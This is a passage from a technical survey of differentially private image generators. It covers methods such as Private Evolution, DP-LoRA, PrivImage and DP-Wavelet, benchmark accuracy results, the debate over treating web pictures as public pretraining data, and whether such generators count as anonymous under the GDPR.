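| D | 3 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| E | 0 | +7 | 7 | 0 | 0% |

The program then draws five parents using these probabilities, perhaps A three times and B and C once each. The generator makes one variation for each draw, and these five images are the candidates for the next round. The threshold removed E, whose 7 votes came only from noise, but it also removed D, which was the closest match for three scans.

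Adding or removing one scan changes one count by 1, so the sensitivity is 1. Noise of 5 then gives this round an epsilon just under 1 at a delta of 0.00001. Running $T$ rounds with noise $\sigma$ gives the same epsilon and delta as running one round with noise $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$. Sixteen rounds at the same total epsilon would therefore need noise of 20 in each round, which would obscure most of these counts. With 10,000 scans, A would have about 5,200 votes and the noise would hardly matter.

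Lin and colleagues measure closeness using features from a public network rather than raw pixels, which change a lot when an object moves a few pixels. They also compare each photograph with the average of several variations of a candidate, since the next round will contain variations and not the candidate. For labelled data, they run the process separately in each class, which leaves epsilon unchanged because each photograph belongs to one class.

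The company that runs the public generator receives only images chosen by noisy votes, never a photograph, and the privacy guarantee covers all of those images. As Ponomareva and colleagues note, this lets a dataset holder use models available only through an online service. It also avoids the difficult engineering of private training.

Lin and colleagues' method lets the holder draw more images without further privacy loss by asking the generator for variations of the finished set, which is post-processing. Li, Gong and colleagues (2023) object in *PRIVIMAGE* that the privacy analysis does not cover repeated requests for new images, but their objection holds only if the holder runs the voting again.

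Private Evolution can only choose among pictures that the public generator can produce. With a generator trained on ImageNet, it did well on CIFAR-10, which has similar subjects. On microscope images of lymph nodes, it trailed private fine-tuning by about eleven points of downstream accuracy. For cases where no suitable generator exists, *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 3* (Lin, Baltrusaitis and Wang, 2025) replaces the generator with a simulator, such as a computer graphics program, which needs no training photographs but must be available for the subject.

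McMillan, Talwar and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering*, asked why the method works. Earlier theory assumed that the generator's variations spread out equally in every direction, and implied that halving the error in a 128-dimensional feature space takes about $2^{128}$ times as many records. They instead assume that the variations stay within a region of lower dimension $k$ and often move towards the private data. The error then falls roughly as $n^{-1/k}$, where $n$ is the number of records. When $k$ is 15, halving the error still takes about 33,000 times as many records, so their analysis explains why the generator helps but does not fully explain the good results.

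They also found that the voting can lose whole clusters. If a collection consists of ten equal clusters and the program draws ten parents at random, each cluster has a 35% chance of getting none, so three or four clusters drop out on average. They may never return, because the next candidates are variations of the survivors. Keeping the candidates with the most votes can also fail, since several may come from the same large cluster. Their remedy, GAPE, considers the distances between candidates when selecting. It provably covers every cluster if the clusters lie far apart and each is large enough. The required size grows roughly with the square root of the collection's size, so a rare disease with a few dozen scans would probably be too small. They tested GAPE only on text.

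### Training fewer parameters

Starting from a public model leaves less to learn during private training. However, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues still added noise to each of their pretrained model's more than 80 million parameters, including those that hardly needed to change.

DP-LDM (2024) starts with a latent diffusion model, which works on compressed images, and retrains only its attention layers and the part that reads class labels. The attention layers let each part of a picture use information from the other parts and the prompt. DP-LoRA (2025) goes further by leaving each large table of weights $W$ fixed and training two thin tables, $B$ and $A$, so that the model uses $W+BA$. If $W$ is 1,000 by 1,000, $B$ is 1,000 by 4 and $A$ is 4 by 1,000, the number of trained weights falls from a million to 8,000. The length of the noise vector falls from 1,000 times the noise on one weight to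 about 89 times.

Training all the attention layers can still fail. *DP-SAPF* tested DP-LoRA on CIFAR-10 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 at an epsilon of 10, and classifiers trained on the generated images reached 13.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. Leaving the attention layer in the middle of the network out of training raised accuracy to 69.7%. That layer's gradients were small compared with the noise, so training made mostly random changes to a layer that strongly affects the whole picture.

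DP-SAPF uses part of its privacy budget to choose which tables of attention weights to train, because finding the harmful layer by trying versions on the sensitive images until one works would not be private. It calculates each photograph's gradient for every table, clips and adds up the gradients, and adds noise. It then keeps the tables with the largest results and trains only those, with DP-LoRA's thin corrections. This gave 74.6%, compared with 82.4% for the same kind of training without privacy. Results changed little when it kept anywhere from 20% to 50% of the tables. The method does not show whether the sensitive images were already in the public model's training data. The paper acknowledges this risk and tries to reduce it by testing four public models.

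### Choosing what to learn first

PrivImage pretrains on public images chosen to resemble the private ones, because Li, Gong and colleagues noticed that such images help more. They train a classifier on the labels of the public images and use it to assign the $k_1$ most likely labels to each private photograph. They then count how often each label appears, add noise to the counts, and pretrain only on public images whose labels have the highest noisy counts. Each photograph raises $k_1$ of the counts by 1, so the sensitivity is $\sqrt{k_1}$.

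The paper's example has a private set of three horse pictures and a public set that contains only zebras and bees. The classifier labels all three horses as zebras. Adding noise changes the count from 3 zebras and 0 bees to 2.7 and 1.5, so the generator pretrains on the public zebra pictures. The count uses a negligible part of the privacy budget because it consists of only a few numbers and is taken only once.

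PrivImage kept about 1% of ImageNet for pretraining, and this smaller dataset calls for a smaller model. On CIFAR-10 its diffusion model had 1.8 million parameters, compared with 80 million for the method of Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, which makes the noise vector nearly seven times shorter. PrivImage still needs public images that resemble the private ones, and it drops rare content on purpose because noise makes small counts unreliable.

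DP-FETA, introduced in *From Easy to Hard* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2025), needs no public images. It first trains the generator on "central images", each an average of many private photographs with noise added. Before averaging, the program limits the length of each photograph, treated as a vector of pixel values, to a fixed maximum. For 6,000 pictures of digits with pixels from 0 to 1, a maximum length of 10 and a $\sigma$ of 5, the noise on each pixel is about 0.008, too faint to see. The average shows a rough outline and typical colours. DP-SGD then starts with a model that has already learned these, and can use its limited number of updates to learn detail.

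An average works well for similar images, such as digits or chest X-rays, but an average of many different street scenes is a blur. FETA-Pro, the method in *From Easy to Hard++* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026), therefore adds a stage between the central images and the full photographs. This stage uses DP-MERF's random features, which capture texture and edges that averaging destroys. On CIFAR-10, images made from central images alone had an entropy (a measure of visual complexity) of 0.522, compared with 1.064 for images made from the random features and 1.243 for the original photographs.

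A diffusion model cannot easily learn from such features because it trains on partly noisy images, and the right features for each noise level are hard to work out. FETA-Pro trains a small GAN-style generator to match the noisy features, trains the diffusion model on that generator's images, and then trains it on the photographs with DP-SGD. The extra stage added 0.3% to the training time on CIFAR-10. At an epsilon of 1, FETA-Pro improved FID by an average of 25.7% over the best earlier method.

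The results depend heavily on how the holder divides epsilon among the three stages. The paper recommends giving the smallest share to the central images and the largest to the photographs. The earlier DPImageBench comparison found that adding DP-FETA's first stage to other methods did not always improve them. PrivImage and DP-FETA also have the batch-size flaw described in the previous section.

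In *Decomposing Private Image Generation via Coarse-to-Fine Wavelet Modeling*, Bayrooti, Esteves and colleagues (2026) learn only a coarse version of the private images, which is the easy part. A wavelet transform splits a picture into this coarse version and the details needed to restore the original. In its simplest form, it replaces four neighbouring pixels, say 8 and 6 above 4 and 2, with their average, 5, and three differences: 1 from left to right, 2 from top to bottom and 0 across the diagonal. Adding and subtracting the differences recovers all four pixels. Repeating the averaging three times turns a 256-by-256 picture into a 32-by-32 one, with one sixty-fourth as many numbers.

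DP-Wavelet starts with a public autoregressive model that produces the coarse parts of a picture before the fine ones. It continues training the model with DP-SGD on the coarse parts of the private images. The privately trained model then produces the coarse part of each new picture, and the original public model fills in the rest. This last step is post-processing, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

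Bayrooti and colleagues assume that fine detail, such as skin texture, is generic. If this is wrong, the privacy guarantee still holds, because the private detail never enters the training, but the generated images may be less useful. For example, the diagnosis in a skin photograph may depend on fine texture, and a public model would fill in something plausible but unrelated to the disease. The researchers tested the method on everyday scenes and celebrity portraits.

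They also treat the captions as public, which a hospital could not do if the captions named a diagnosis, though they suggest generating prompts with a separate private text model. Few studies have examined private autoregressive image models. Bayrooti and colleagues report that an initial test in *Implementing Adaptations for Vision AutoRegressive Model* (2025) found that these models performed worse than diffusion models under standard private training.

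### Why high resolution and many classes are harder

At higher resolution, more numbers need noise. In GS-WGAN, the upstream gradient grows from 784 numbers for a small grey picture to 196,608 for a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels. The noise vector becomes about 16 times longer, while the clipped signal stays the same length. In a diffusion model, larger pictures usually call for a larger network, which also means more numbers need noise. DP-SGD also has to calculate a separate gradient for each photograph, and Dockhorn and colleagues report that in commonly used software the memory needed grows with the square of the batch size. Large batches are the main defence against noise, and high resolution makes them much more computationally demanding.

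The methods that reach high resolution rely on a public model for fine detail. DP-LDM works on compressed images, DP-Wavelet on coarse ones, and Private Evolution on finished images of any size. Lin and colleagues ran Private Evolution with Stable Diffusion on 100 photographs of each of two cats, at 512 by 512 pixels, and the generated images kept each cat's distinctive appearance.

Varied images are harder to model with differential privacy, even at low resolution. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues point out that MNIST, pictures of clothing and small celebrity portraits have plain backgrounds and features that recur from picture to picture. The model can learn each feature from thousands of images, so the noise added for privacy averages out. CIFAR-10 has objects in many positions against many backgrounds, so fewer images share each feature. It also has only 50,000 training images, compared with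 162,000 for the portraits.

Dividing a dataset into more classes leaves fewer photographs in each. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training photographs per class and ImageNet about 1,300, but the noise needed for a given epsilon does not shrink with class size. In Private Evolution, 1,300 votes spread over 1,000 candidates for a class would average 1.3 each, too few to detect under noise of 20. With ten candidates the average would be 130, well above the noise, but the holder would then have only ten chosen pictures, plus variations on them, to represent 1,300 photographs.

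## How useful private synthetic images are, and how much they owe to public photographs

The private generators that handle varied colour photographs best all start from a model already trained on other photographs, an approach called public pretraining. The holder first trains on images treated as free of privacy concerns, then continues on the sensitive ones with differential privacy, which covers only the second stage. The survey *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) describes this as transfer learning with a private second step, and cites language models that lost little accuracy when trained this way. For images, pretraining can have a far larger effect than epsilon.

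### Accuracy on seven datasets

Gong and colleagues ran twelve private generators under the same conditions. They shrank the larger pictures to 32 by 32 pixels, produced 60,000 synthetic images per dataset with each generator, trained classifiers on those images and tested the classifiers on real ones. Seven of the generators used only the private images. The other five also used pretraining on public images, mostly ImageNet. This table gives the best accuracy in each group, in per cent.

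| Private dataset | No public images, epsilon 1 | No public images, epsilon 10 | Public images, epsilon 1 | Public images, epsilon 10 | Real images, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.6 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 97.8 | 99.7 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 81.7 | 87.3 | 79.9 | 87.1 | 94.5 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 35.1 | 43.3 | 74.5 | 78.4 | 93.1 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 6.0 | 8.1 | 15.4 | 33.2 | 74.6 |
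| EuroSAT (satellite pictures) | 58.0 | 75.0 | 70.7 | 83.6 | 97.5 |
| CelebA (male or female face) | 83.0 | 94.2 | 90.8 | 94.0 | 97.7 |
| Camelyon (tissue with or without tumour) | 83.2 | 82.9 | 85.2 | 87.0 | 87.7 |

Each figure comes from the method that did best on that dataset, so a data holder who has to choose a method in advance should expect somewhat lower figures.

Public images don't improve results on digits and clothing, or on faces at an epsilon of 10. They greatly improve results on CIFAR-10, which has varied subjects and backgrounds. The cleanest comparison there is between DPDM and PrivImage, which is DPDM with pretraining on public images. At an epsilon of 10, DPDM reached 36.8% and PrivImage 78.4%, a difference of 41.6 points. Tightening epsilon from 10 to 1 lowered PrivImage's result by only 3.9 points, so public photographs helped about ten times as much on this dataset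 as a tenfold larger privacy budget.

The synthetic tissue images give accuracy within a point of the real ones, but the classifier only has to choose between two classes. On CIFAR-100, the dataset most like ImageNet in variety, the best private method (DP-LoRA) lost more than half of the accuracy that real photographs give.

Image quality again predicted classifier accuracy poorly. On MNIST, DP-LoRA's images had a very poor FID of 95.4 (lower is better) but trained a classifier to 97.1% accuracy. GS-WGAN's images had a better FID of 47.7 but trained one to only 75.3%. Ponomareva and colleagues give the same warning about FID, and say that generating realistic private images remains a challenge after years of research.

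### Choosing a classifier on the test set

Gong and colleagues found that the original evaluations of Private Evolution, GS-WGAN, DP-LoRA, DP-FETA and PrivImage all compared versions of a classifier saved at different points in training and chose one by its score on the private test images. This inflates accuracy and adds privacy loss that the evaluations did not count.

The corrected procedure sets aside some private images for validation, separate from those used to train the generator and those used for the test. It counts how many validation images each saved classifier labels correctly, adds noise of scale $1/\varepsilon$ to each count, and keeps the classifier with the highest noisy count. No photograph is in both the training and validation sets, so the privacy loss for each is bounded by the larger of the training and selection epsilons, not their sum.

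At an epsilon of 1, the noise from this correction typically shifts a count by about one of CIFAR-10's 5,000 validation images, or 0.02 percentage points. With an effect that small, there is little excuse for reporting the inflated number.

A data holder with no spare private images can choose a classifier by testing candidates on synthetic images. This uses no extra privacy budget, but the chosen classifier can be much less accurate. With DP-LoRA on MNIST at an epsilon of 1, its accuracy was 50.8 points lower than that of the classifier chosen on the real test set. At an epsilon of 10, the average loss in accuracy across methods and datasets was 3.0%, compared with 1.12% when choosing by the noisy count.

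The benchmark's corrected figures are sometimes higher than the inflated ones, by up to 5.6 points. That can't happen if only the choice of classifier changed, so retraining probably affected the results too. A lead of one or two points between two methods therefore means very little. Small differences in *DP-SAPF*'s results also mean little, because its accuracy on tissue images with one public model fell from 79.8% to 71.7% as epsilon rose from 1 to 10, when the weaker privacy should have raised it.

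### Bigger pictures and bigger collections

All the figures in the table are for thumbnails. When Gong and colleagues generated celebrity faces at higher resolution, at an epsilon of 10, average accuracy in classifying sex fell from 84.0% at 32 by 32 pixels to 76.6% at 64 by 64 and 65.6% at 128 by 128. That last average is barely better than the roughly 61% that several failed methods scored, most likely because one sex makes up about 61% of the test set and the classifier always chose it. PrivImage fell from 92.0% to 61.2%, while DP-LDM, which works on compressed images, kept 83.6%. The researchers left the generators at their small default size, and larger ones might have done better.

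The 2026 results in *DP-SAPF* come from the same evaluation framework, but its generators are adapted from Stable Diffusion, have about a billion parameters, and keep the pictures at their original resolution. On celebrity faces at 256 by 256 pixels, its best classifiers reached 92.1% at an epsilon of 10 and 88.5% at an epsilon of 1, so high resolution is no longer a barrier for faces. But Stable Diffusion trained on billions of web pictures, and because these are portraits of famous people, it may well have learned their faces before the private training began.

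The large models did worse on less familiar subjects. On OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans in four classes, their best result at an epsilon of 10 was 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. On CIFAR-10 their best was 74.6%, a little below PrivImage's tiny network. The starting model can also matter more than the method. DP-LoRA reached 77.2% on CIFAR-10 with the benchmark's small generator and 13.3% with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

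Camelyon is the largest private collection in either study. *DP-SAPF* trained on 302,436 of its tissue images, in two classes. ImageNet, which Gong and colleagues used only as the public dataset, has more than four times as many training photographs and 500 times as many classes. The best private accuracy fell from 78.4% with ten classes to 33.2% with a hundred, and ImageNet has a thousand. But ImageNet also has about 1,300 photographs per class, compared with 450 in CIFAR-100's training split, so the noise would hurt each class less.

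### Training the classifier directly

A holder who only wants a classifier can train it directly on the private photographs with DP-SGD, without making synthetic images. In principle, the best direct method must do at least as well as the best method that uses synthetic images, because a classifier trained on private synthetic images is itself differentially private by post-processing. In practice, direct training does far better on CIFAR-10, even at smaller epsilons.

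| Route to a CIFAR-10 classifier | No public images | ImageNet pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Direct training (Mokhtari and colleagues) | 69.2% at epsilon 3 | 94.7% at epsilon 1 |
| Through synthetic images (Gong and colleagues) | 43.3% at epsilon 10 | 74.5% at epsilon 1 |

Despite those lost points, synthetic images have benefits, which Zhou and colleagues list: people can look at the data to find problems, train any kind of model on it without special software, and train as many models as they like with no further privacy loss. A laboratory that wants to replace a dataset, rather than train a single classifier, needs these benefits.

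For ImageNet, training a classifier directly under differential privacy gives a useful indication of what to expect from private synthetic images. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022, later updated) reports a best accuracy of 39.39% for private training without other images, at an epsilon of 8. The best non-private model trained only on ImageNet gets at least 86.7%, so the private one makes more than four times as many mistakes. Those figures are from 2024, and newer methods may have improved on them. With pretraining on four billion web images, private training reached 86.8% at an epsilon of 1.

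Images from a private generator trained on ImageNet alone would lower classifier accuracy both because they are synthetic and because of the privacy protection. Without any privacy protection, the best full replacement for ImageNet lowered a standard classifier's accuracy by about four points, and most classifiers' by six to eight. Blurring every face lowers accuracy by 0.7 points but gives no formal privacy guarantee.

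Zhou and colleagues trained a simple two-layer network on private synthetic data and beat the best directly trained private classifiers on standard datasets, a result they call very surprising. But the network trained on synthetic CLIP embeddings, the lists of numbers CLIP uses to represent images, and not on pictures. The pictures they generated only matched earlier private image methods. Tramèr and colleagues also note that a CLIP model classifies CIFAR-10 with 96.2% accuracy without training on any of its images. Beating other private methods on that dataset with CLIP's help is therefore weak evidence about datasets poorly represented in CLIP's training data.

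Chung and colleagues found that diffusion images often balance accuracy and privacy better than DP-SGD, but they measured privacy with current membership attacks, and most of the diffusion models they tested had no differential privacy guarantee. The finding supports a hospital sharing such images with partners it trusts, but it does not show that private synthetic images beat private classifiers under the same privacy guarantee.

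### People in small groups

Chung and colleagues also report that the diffusion route sometimes served under-represented groups better than DP-SGD did. DP-SGD is likely to serve such groups badly because its noise can overwhelm their small contribution to each update. If 100 of 50,000 photographs show people with a rare skin condition, a batch of 4,096 contains about eight of them. With gradients clipped to length 1, those eight can move the sum by at most 8, while the noise on a generator of 3.8 million parameters has a length of about 1,950. Some of the noise averages out over thousands of updates, but the majority's signal is hundreds of times stronger, so the remaining noise obscures it much less.

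The same arithmetic applies to a generator trained with DP-SGD, so making the images private probably loses some of the advantage that Chung and colleagues saw. Overall accuracy would not reveal this loss, because even if the classifier failed on every future patient like those 100, accuracy on a test set with the same mix would drop by only 0.2 points. A holder therefore has to measure accuracy for each group separately before deleting the originals, but the benchmark's tables give only one accuracy figure per dataset.

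### ImageNet as the public dataset

The best results on varied photographs depend on treating some other photographs as public. Gong and colleagues say that datasets such as ImageNet are "openly available" and raise no privacy concerns, but that LAION does raise them, so they rule it out. Yet the same four researchers also wrote *DP-SAPF*, which starts from Stable Diffusion, a model trained on LAION's pictures.

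The proposal to replace ImageNet assumes that the dataset exposes the people in its 243,198 pictures with faces. This contradicts the view that ImageNet is harmless, which would leave no need to replace it. If ImageNet does expose those people, a generator pretrained on it gives them no protection, however small the epsilon on its second dataset.

A laboratory that wants to replace ImageNet cannot also use it as the public dataset, because ImageNet is then the sensitive one. It can train without public images, in which case the direct classifier's 39% accuracy is the best guide to what to expect. Or it can pretrain on a larger web collection and reach accuracies between 80% and 90%, at least for classifiers. Pretraining protects ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs by relying on billions of others that come from the same kinds of website and have been checked less closely.

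Some of these "public" collections are less open than the private ones. The four billion images used for the 86.8% result come from JFT, a dataset that Google has not released. Tramèr and colleagues point out that, by contrast, anyone can download the supposedly private dataset in that experiment.

### The case against calling the web public

Tramèr and colleagues make the fullest argument against this practice. They start from the undisputed fact that the guarantee covers the second dataset but not the photographs used for pretraining.

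They add that large models memorise part of their pretraining data, and that private fine-tuning does not remove it. In their example, a company takes GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and fine-tunes it on customers' messages with an epsilon of 0.1. A customer called Peter W. types his name, and the model completes his phone number. The company can truthfully say that its guarantee held, because the number came from GPT-2's original training data, which included a technical report he had once sent to the government. Peter W. is a real person, and GPT-2 had in fact memorised his number.

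How far this carries over to images depends on the generator. The networks in DPImageBench have about 3.8 million parameters, or three per ImageNet photograph, so they are unlikely to store many of those photographs. VAR-d30, which reproduced hundreds of ImageNet photographs, has more than 1,600 parameters per ImageNet photograph. Researchers have also extracted training images from Stable Diffusion. *DP-SAPF* keeps all of Stable Diffusion's original weights fixed and trains only small corrections, so whatever the model had memorised is most likely still there.

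A picture is not free to use just because people can reach it on the web. Some people post for one purpose, as Peter W. did. Others never posted at all. GPT-2's training data, for example, included a transcript of thousands of chat messages whose writers probably did not know they had been recorded, and badly configured security cameras stream their footage to anyone who finds the address.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that training a model on public material can cause harm beyond the harm of publishing it, because the model can spread the information to new settings and many more people. They compare this to doxing, where someone gathers a person's scattered details and posts them in one place. As with stored datasets, the argument is weaker for pictures that are famous or easy to find.

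They conclude that calling such a model "privacy-preserving" misleads people whose pictures were in the first, unprotected dataset. If one of those pictures leaks, the label may also damage trust in differential privacy where institutions apply it to everyone's data, as in the US census. They argue that this would be hard to fix with better explanations, because people already struggle to understand the guarantee when there is only one dataset, and adding an unprotected one makes it harder. Ordinary models can also leak pictures, but they are not marketed as private.

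This objection seems right within limits, but it applies more strongly to replacing ImageNet than to a hospital's scans. A hospital that fine-tunes a public model on its scans does protect its patients, and it can answer most of the objection by stating exactly whom the privacy guarantee covers. That answer doesn't work for someone replacing ImageNet, because the guarantee leaves out the people in the public model's training photographs, who are in the same position as the people in ImageNet.

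Tramèr and colleagues also worry that the best pretrained models are too large to run on people's own devices. The private ImageNet classifiers they cite have over 250 million parameters, so users would have to send their data to a company's servers. This matters less for replacing a dataset, since the holder already has all the photographs in one place and can train there if it has the hardware.

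### Whether the scores measure private learning at all

All ten CIFAR-10 classes are also in ImageNet, so a generator pretrained on ImageNet has already learned what a horse or a lorry looks like. Tramèr and colleagues doubt that it learns much more from private fine-tuning than how to produce small images of them. They point to results that need no private data, such as CLIP's 96.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and another model's 85.7% on ImageNet. Both results have perfect privacy (an epsilon of 0) for the images being classified.

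Private data usually differ from web pictures, and that difference is often why the data are private. In its makers' tests, BASIC-L, another model pretrained on web images, scored 59.6% at telling tissue images with tumours from those without, just above guessing. Tramèr and colleagues therefore describe two possible worlds, which they call Transfermania and Privacyland. In Transfermania, web pictures cover the sensitive tasks well enough for pretraining to nearly solve the problem, while in Privacyland they do not.

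In the main reply, Berrada and colleagues pretrained classifiers on large public image collections, fine-tuned them privately on chest X-rays, and came fairly close to the best non-private results. Tramèr and colleagues accept this as evidence for Transfermania, but note that Berrada and colleagues did not train a private classifier without public images, so the results can't show how much the pretraining contributed.

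Mokhtari and colleagues have since run such comparisons on two medical datasets, the CheXpert X-rays and the EyePACS retinal photographs, which are graded for diabetic eye disease. They report AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so guessing gives 50%. These are their best private results for each kind of pretraining, excluding models pretrained on other collections.

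| Pretraining | X-rays, epsilon 1 | X-rays, epsilon 8 | Retinas, epsilon 1 | Retinas, epsilon 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 79.7% | 63.7% | 67.4% |
| ImageNet | 78.5% | 82.6% | 69.3% | 80.8% |
| LAION-2B | 80.6% | 82.3% | 65.5% | 72.3% |

Public photographs helped a great deal on retinas at an epsilon of 8. On X-rays at an epsilon of 1, ImageNet added only 0.3 points. Berrada and colleagues did much better on X-rays, reaching 86.3% at an epsilon of 1 after pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet, so the amount and kind of public data clearly matter for X-rays too. On this evidence, the benefit of public photographs varies across medical images, and a hospital cannot tell in advance how much they would help with its own scans.

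Techniques that improve accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not transfer reliably either. Averaging the gradients of several altered copies of each image helped on CIFAR-10, mostly helped on X-rays and generally hurt on retinal images. Larger batches helped in 80% of the X-ray experiments but did not help on the retinal dataset, EyePACS, perhaps because it has only 35,126 training images. These results are for classifiers. Generators have more to learn, so techniques for training them are unlikely to transfer more easily.

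### How similar the public images have to be

A holder could reduce the problem by using fewer, more carefully chosen public photographs. Gong and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 10, pretraining on different parts of ImageNet. The matched part consists of the 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes that PrivImage selected. PDP-Diffusion, from Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, fine-tunes the whole network, while DP-LoRA trains only small corrections to it.

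| Part of ImageNet used first | PDP-Diffusion | DP-LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Matched 5% | 78.9% | 78.2% |
| Matched 5% and a random 5% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| All of it | 70.1% | 77.2% |
| Random 10% | 59.5% | 69.7% |
| Random 5% | 53.8% | 70.5% |

A twentieth of ImageNet, matched to the private images, gave better results than the whole dataset. This helps privacy because the holder can leave out most of the people in the public dataset. For CIFAR-10, whose classes are animals and vehicles, the matched pictures probably show few faces. But the result also confirms that the high scores depend on public pictures of the same things as the private ones. Replacing ImageNet with Places365, a dataset of scenes, lowered the average accuracy across methods on CIFAR-10 from 48.3% to 42.3%, but on clothing images only from 77.2% to 76.1%.

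Pretraining PrivImage without ImageNet's labels also lowered its accuracy by 34.4 points. On MNIST, pretraining for 400,000 steps gave slightly lower accuracy than pretraining for 25,000.

Pretraining on similar images helps in medicine too, though not enough. *DP-SAPF* tests Private Evolution, which can only choose among images its public model can generate. On retinal scans at an epsilon of 10, Private Evolution reached between 26.1% and 27.4% with three general models and 39.1% with Prompt2med, a version of Stable Diffusion adapted using medical images that someone still had to collect.

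### Doing without other people's photographs

Some methods, such as the simulator version of Private Evolution, need no photographs beyond the private ones. That version is not among the twelve methods in the benchmark, so there is no comparison under the same conditions.

There is more evidence for classifiers. A ScatterNet uses hand-designed filters, which provide useful features without learning from any data. On X-rays at an epsilon of 1, Mokhtari and colleagues got 78.2% from a ScatterNet with a small trained network on top. This is the "None" figure in the table above, and it practically equals the ImageNet result. Tang and colleagues instead pretrain on randomly generated patterns. Their method has the best result on CIFAR-10 among those that use no public photographs, and in a like-for-like test it beat the ScatterNet on retinal images but not on X-rays. The patterns don't depict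 anyone, so pretraining on them raises no question of consent. It is not yet known whether this pretraining would help a generator as much as a classifier.

Tramèr and colleagues also suggest pretraining only on pictures whose subjects have agreed, or pretraining the public model with differential privacy. The second approach would cover people in both the public and private datasets, but a guarantee for each image is too weak for someone whose picture appears on many sites.

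These options are hard to compare while researchers choose their own public data. Published results on CIFAR-10, for example, use anything from all of ImageNet to 2,000 of its pictures or a single image designed for the purpose. In January 2026, Mokhtari and colleagues proposed that all researchers report results at epsilons of 1, 3, 5 and 8, name the privacy accountant, and state which of four levels of public data their method used (none, ImageNet, LAION-2B or anything at all). They chose CheXpert and EyePACS as the main tests because medical images are where people would actually want the protection. They keep CIFAR-10 and ImageNet only for training from scratch, as a laboratory would have to do if it wanted to replace ImageNet without using anyone else's photographs.

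## Whether a generator counts as personal data, and whether the originals can be deleted

Holders who replace photographs with a generator usually hope that data protection law will no longer apply. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous information. If the generator is anonymous, the holder can keep it indefinitely and share it freely. If it is not, the people in the photographs still have rights over it, and the holder must honour those rights without having the photographs to consult.

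### The legal test and the mathematical one

Under the GDPR, information is anonymous if neither the holder nor anyone else could identify the person by any means "reasonably likely to be used". What is reasonably likely depends on cost, time and available technology, so the same information can be anonymous for one recipient but not another, and its status can change over time.

Differential privacy, by contrast, holds against any attacker at any date. It limits how far a release can shift that attacker's belief that a particular photograph was in the data. If the attacker put the chance at $p_0$ before the release and $p$ after it, then, leaving out the tiny delta,

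$$\frac{p}{1-p}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

If someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a colleague is in a cancer dataset, a generator trained on it with an epsilon of 1 can raise that estimate to at most 2.7%, and one trained with an epsilon of 8 can raise it to at most 96.8%. The GDPR doesn't set a probability at which a person counts as identified, so no epsilon guarantees that a generator is legally anonymous.

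A generator can be differentially private without being anonymous, or the reverse. One with a small epsilon per photograph may still expose a patient who has ten scans in the data, or someone whose picture was in the public pretraining set. A generator with no formal guarantee may count as anonymous if its holder trained it on a very large collection, lets only a few employees use it and has tested it thoroughly.

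### What the European Data Protection Board expects

In 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the EU's national authorities coordinate, whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that it does not always do so, and that authorities should decide case by case. Information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. A model built to reproduce a person, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to mimic it, can never be anonymous.

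For other models, the EDPB requires an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about the training subjects directly from the model or obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. This applies to "any data subject", so a low average likelihood is not enough. VAR-d30 reproduced only a tiny share of its ImageNet photographs, but some of those it reproduced probably show faces, and at least one was generated from a class label alone. It would be hard to call a published generator like that anonymous.

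The EDPB also counts membership inference among the risks. A hospital's generator that never copies a scan could therefore still fail to qualify as anonymous if it reveals who was in a training set of cancer patients.

The board lists evidence that authorities may consider. In the table, the right-hand column applies each item to an image generator.

| Evidence the EDPB lists | For an image generator |
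|---|---|
| Choice and filtering of sources | Leaving out pictures of people who are not needed, or blurring their faces |
| Training method | Steps against overfitting, and differential privacy |
| Amount of training data relative to parameters | VAR-d30 has over 1,600 parameters per photograph, the small private diffusion models about three |
| Tests against known attacks | Extraction, membership inference and reconstruction |
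| Documentation | Who ran the tests, when and how, and what they found |

None of these items settles the matter alone. The EDPB notes that a model that withstands known attacks has shown resistance only to those attacks, which is the best argument for a formal guarantee. Output filters carry limited weight because the assessment has to consider someone with direct access to the model. An authority may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use.

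The holder has to prove the claim. If the documentation does not let an authority confirm that the holder took effective measures, the authority can find a breach of the GDPR's accountability rule.

Whether a model is anonymous matters most when its holder had no legal right to process the training images. An authority can fine the holder, or order it to erase the model or some or all of the dataset. But if the holder has made the model anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to its later use, and that the unlawful training does not make that use unlawful. If the model is not anonymous, another company that deploys it should check whether the developer trained it lawfully. A laboratory with a legally doubtful web collection therefore has a strong incentive to claim that its model is anonymous, which gives regulators a strong reason to doubt the claim.

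### National regulators

The Hamburg data protection commissioner had taken a more lenient view in a July 2024 discussion paper on language models. It argued that these models hold fragments of words and the statistical relations between them, so storing one is not processing personal data. Five months later, the EDPB declined to adopt that as a general rule. The argument is weaker for image generators, which can output a recognisable photograph of a real person.

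In guidance from July 2025, France's regulator, the CNIL, followed the EDPB and recommended testing models by attacking them. It also accepted that a system built around a non-anonymous model may fall outside the GDPR if access limits and filters make extracting personal data very unlikely. That could help a laboratory that keeps its generator on a server, but not one that publishes the weights.

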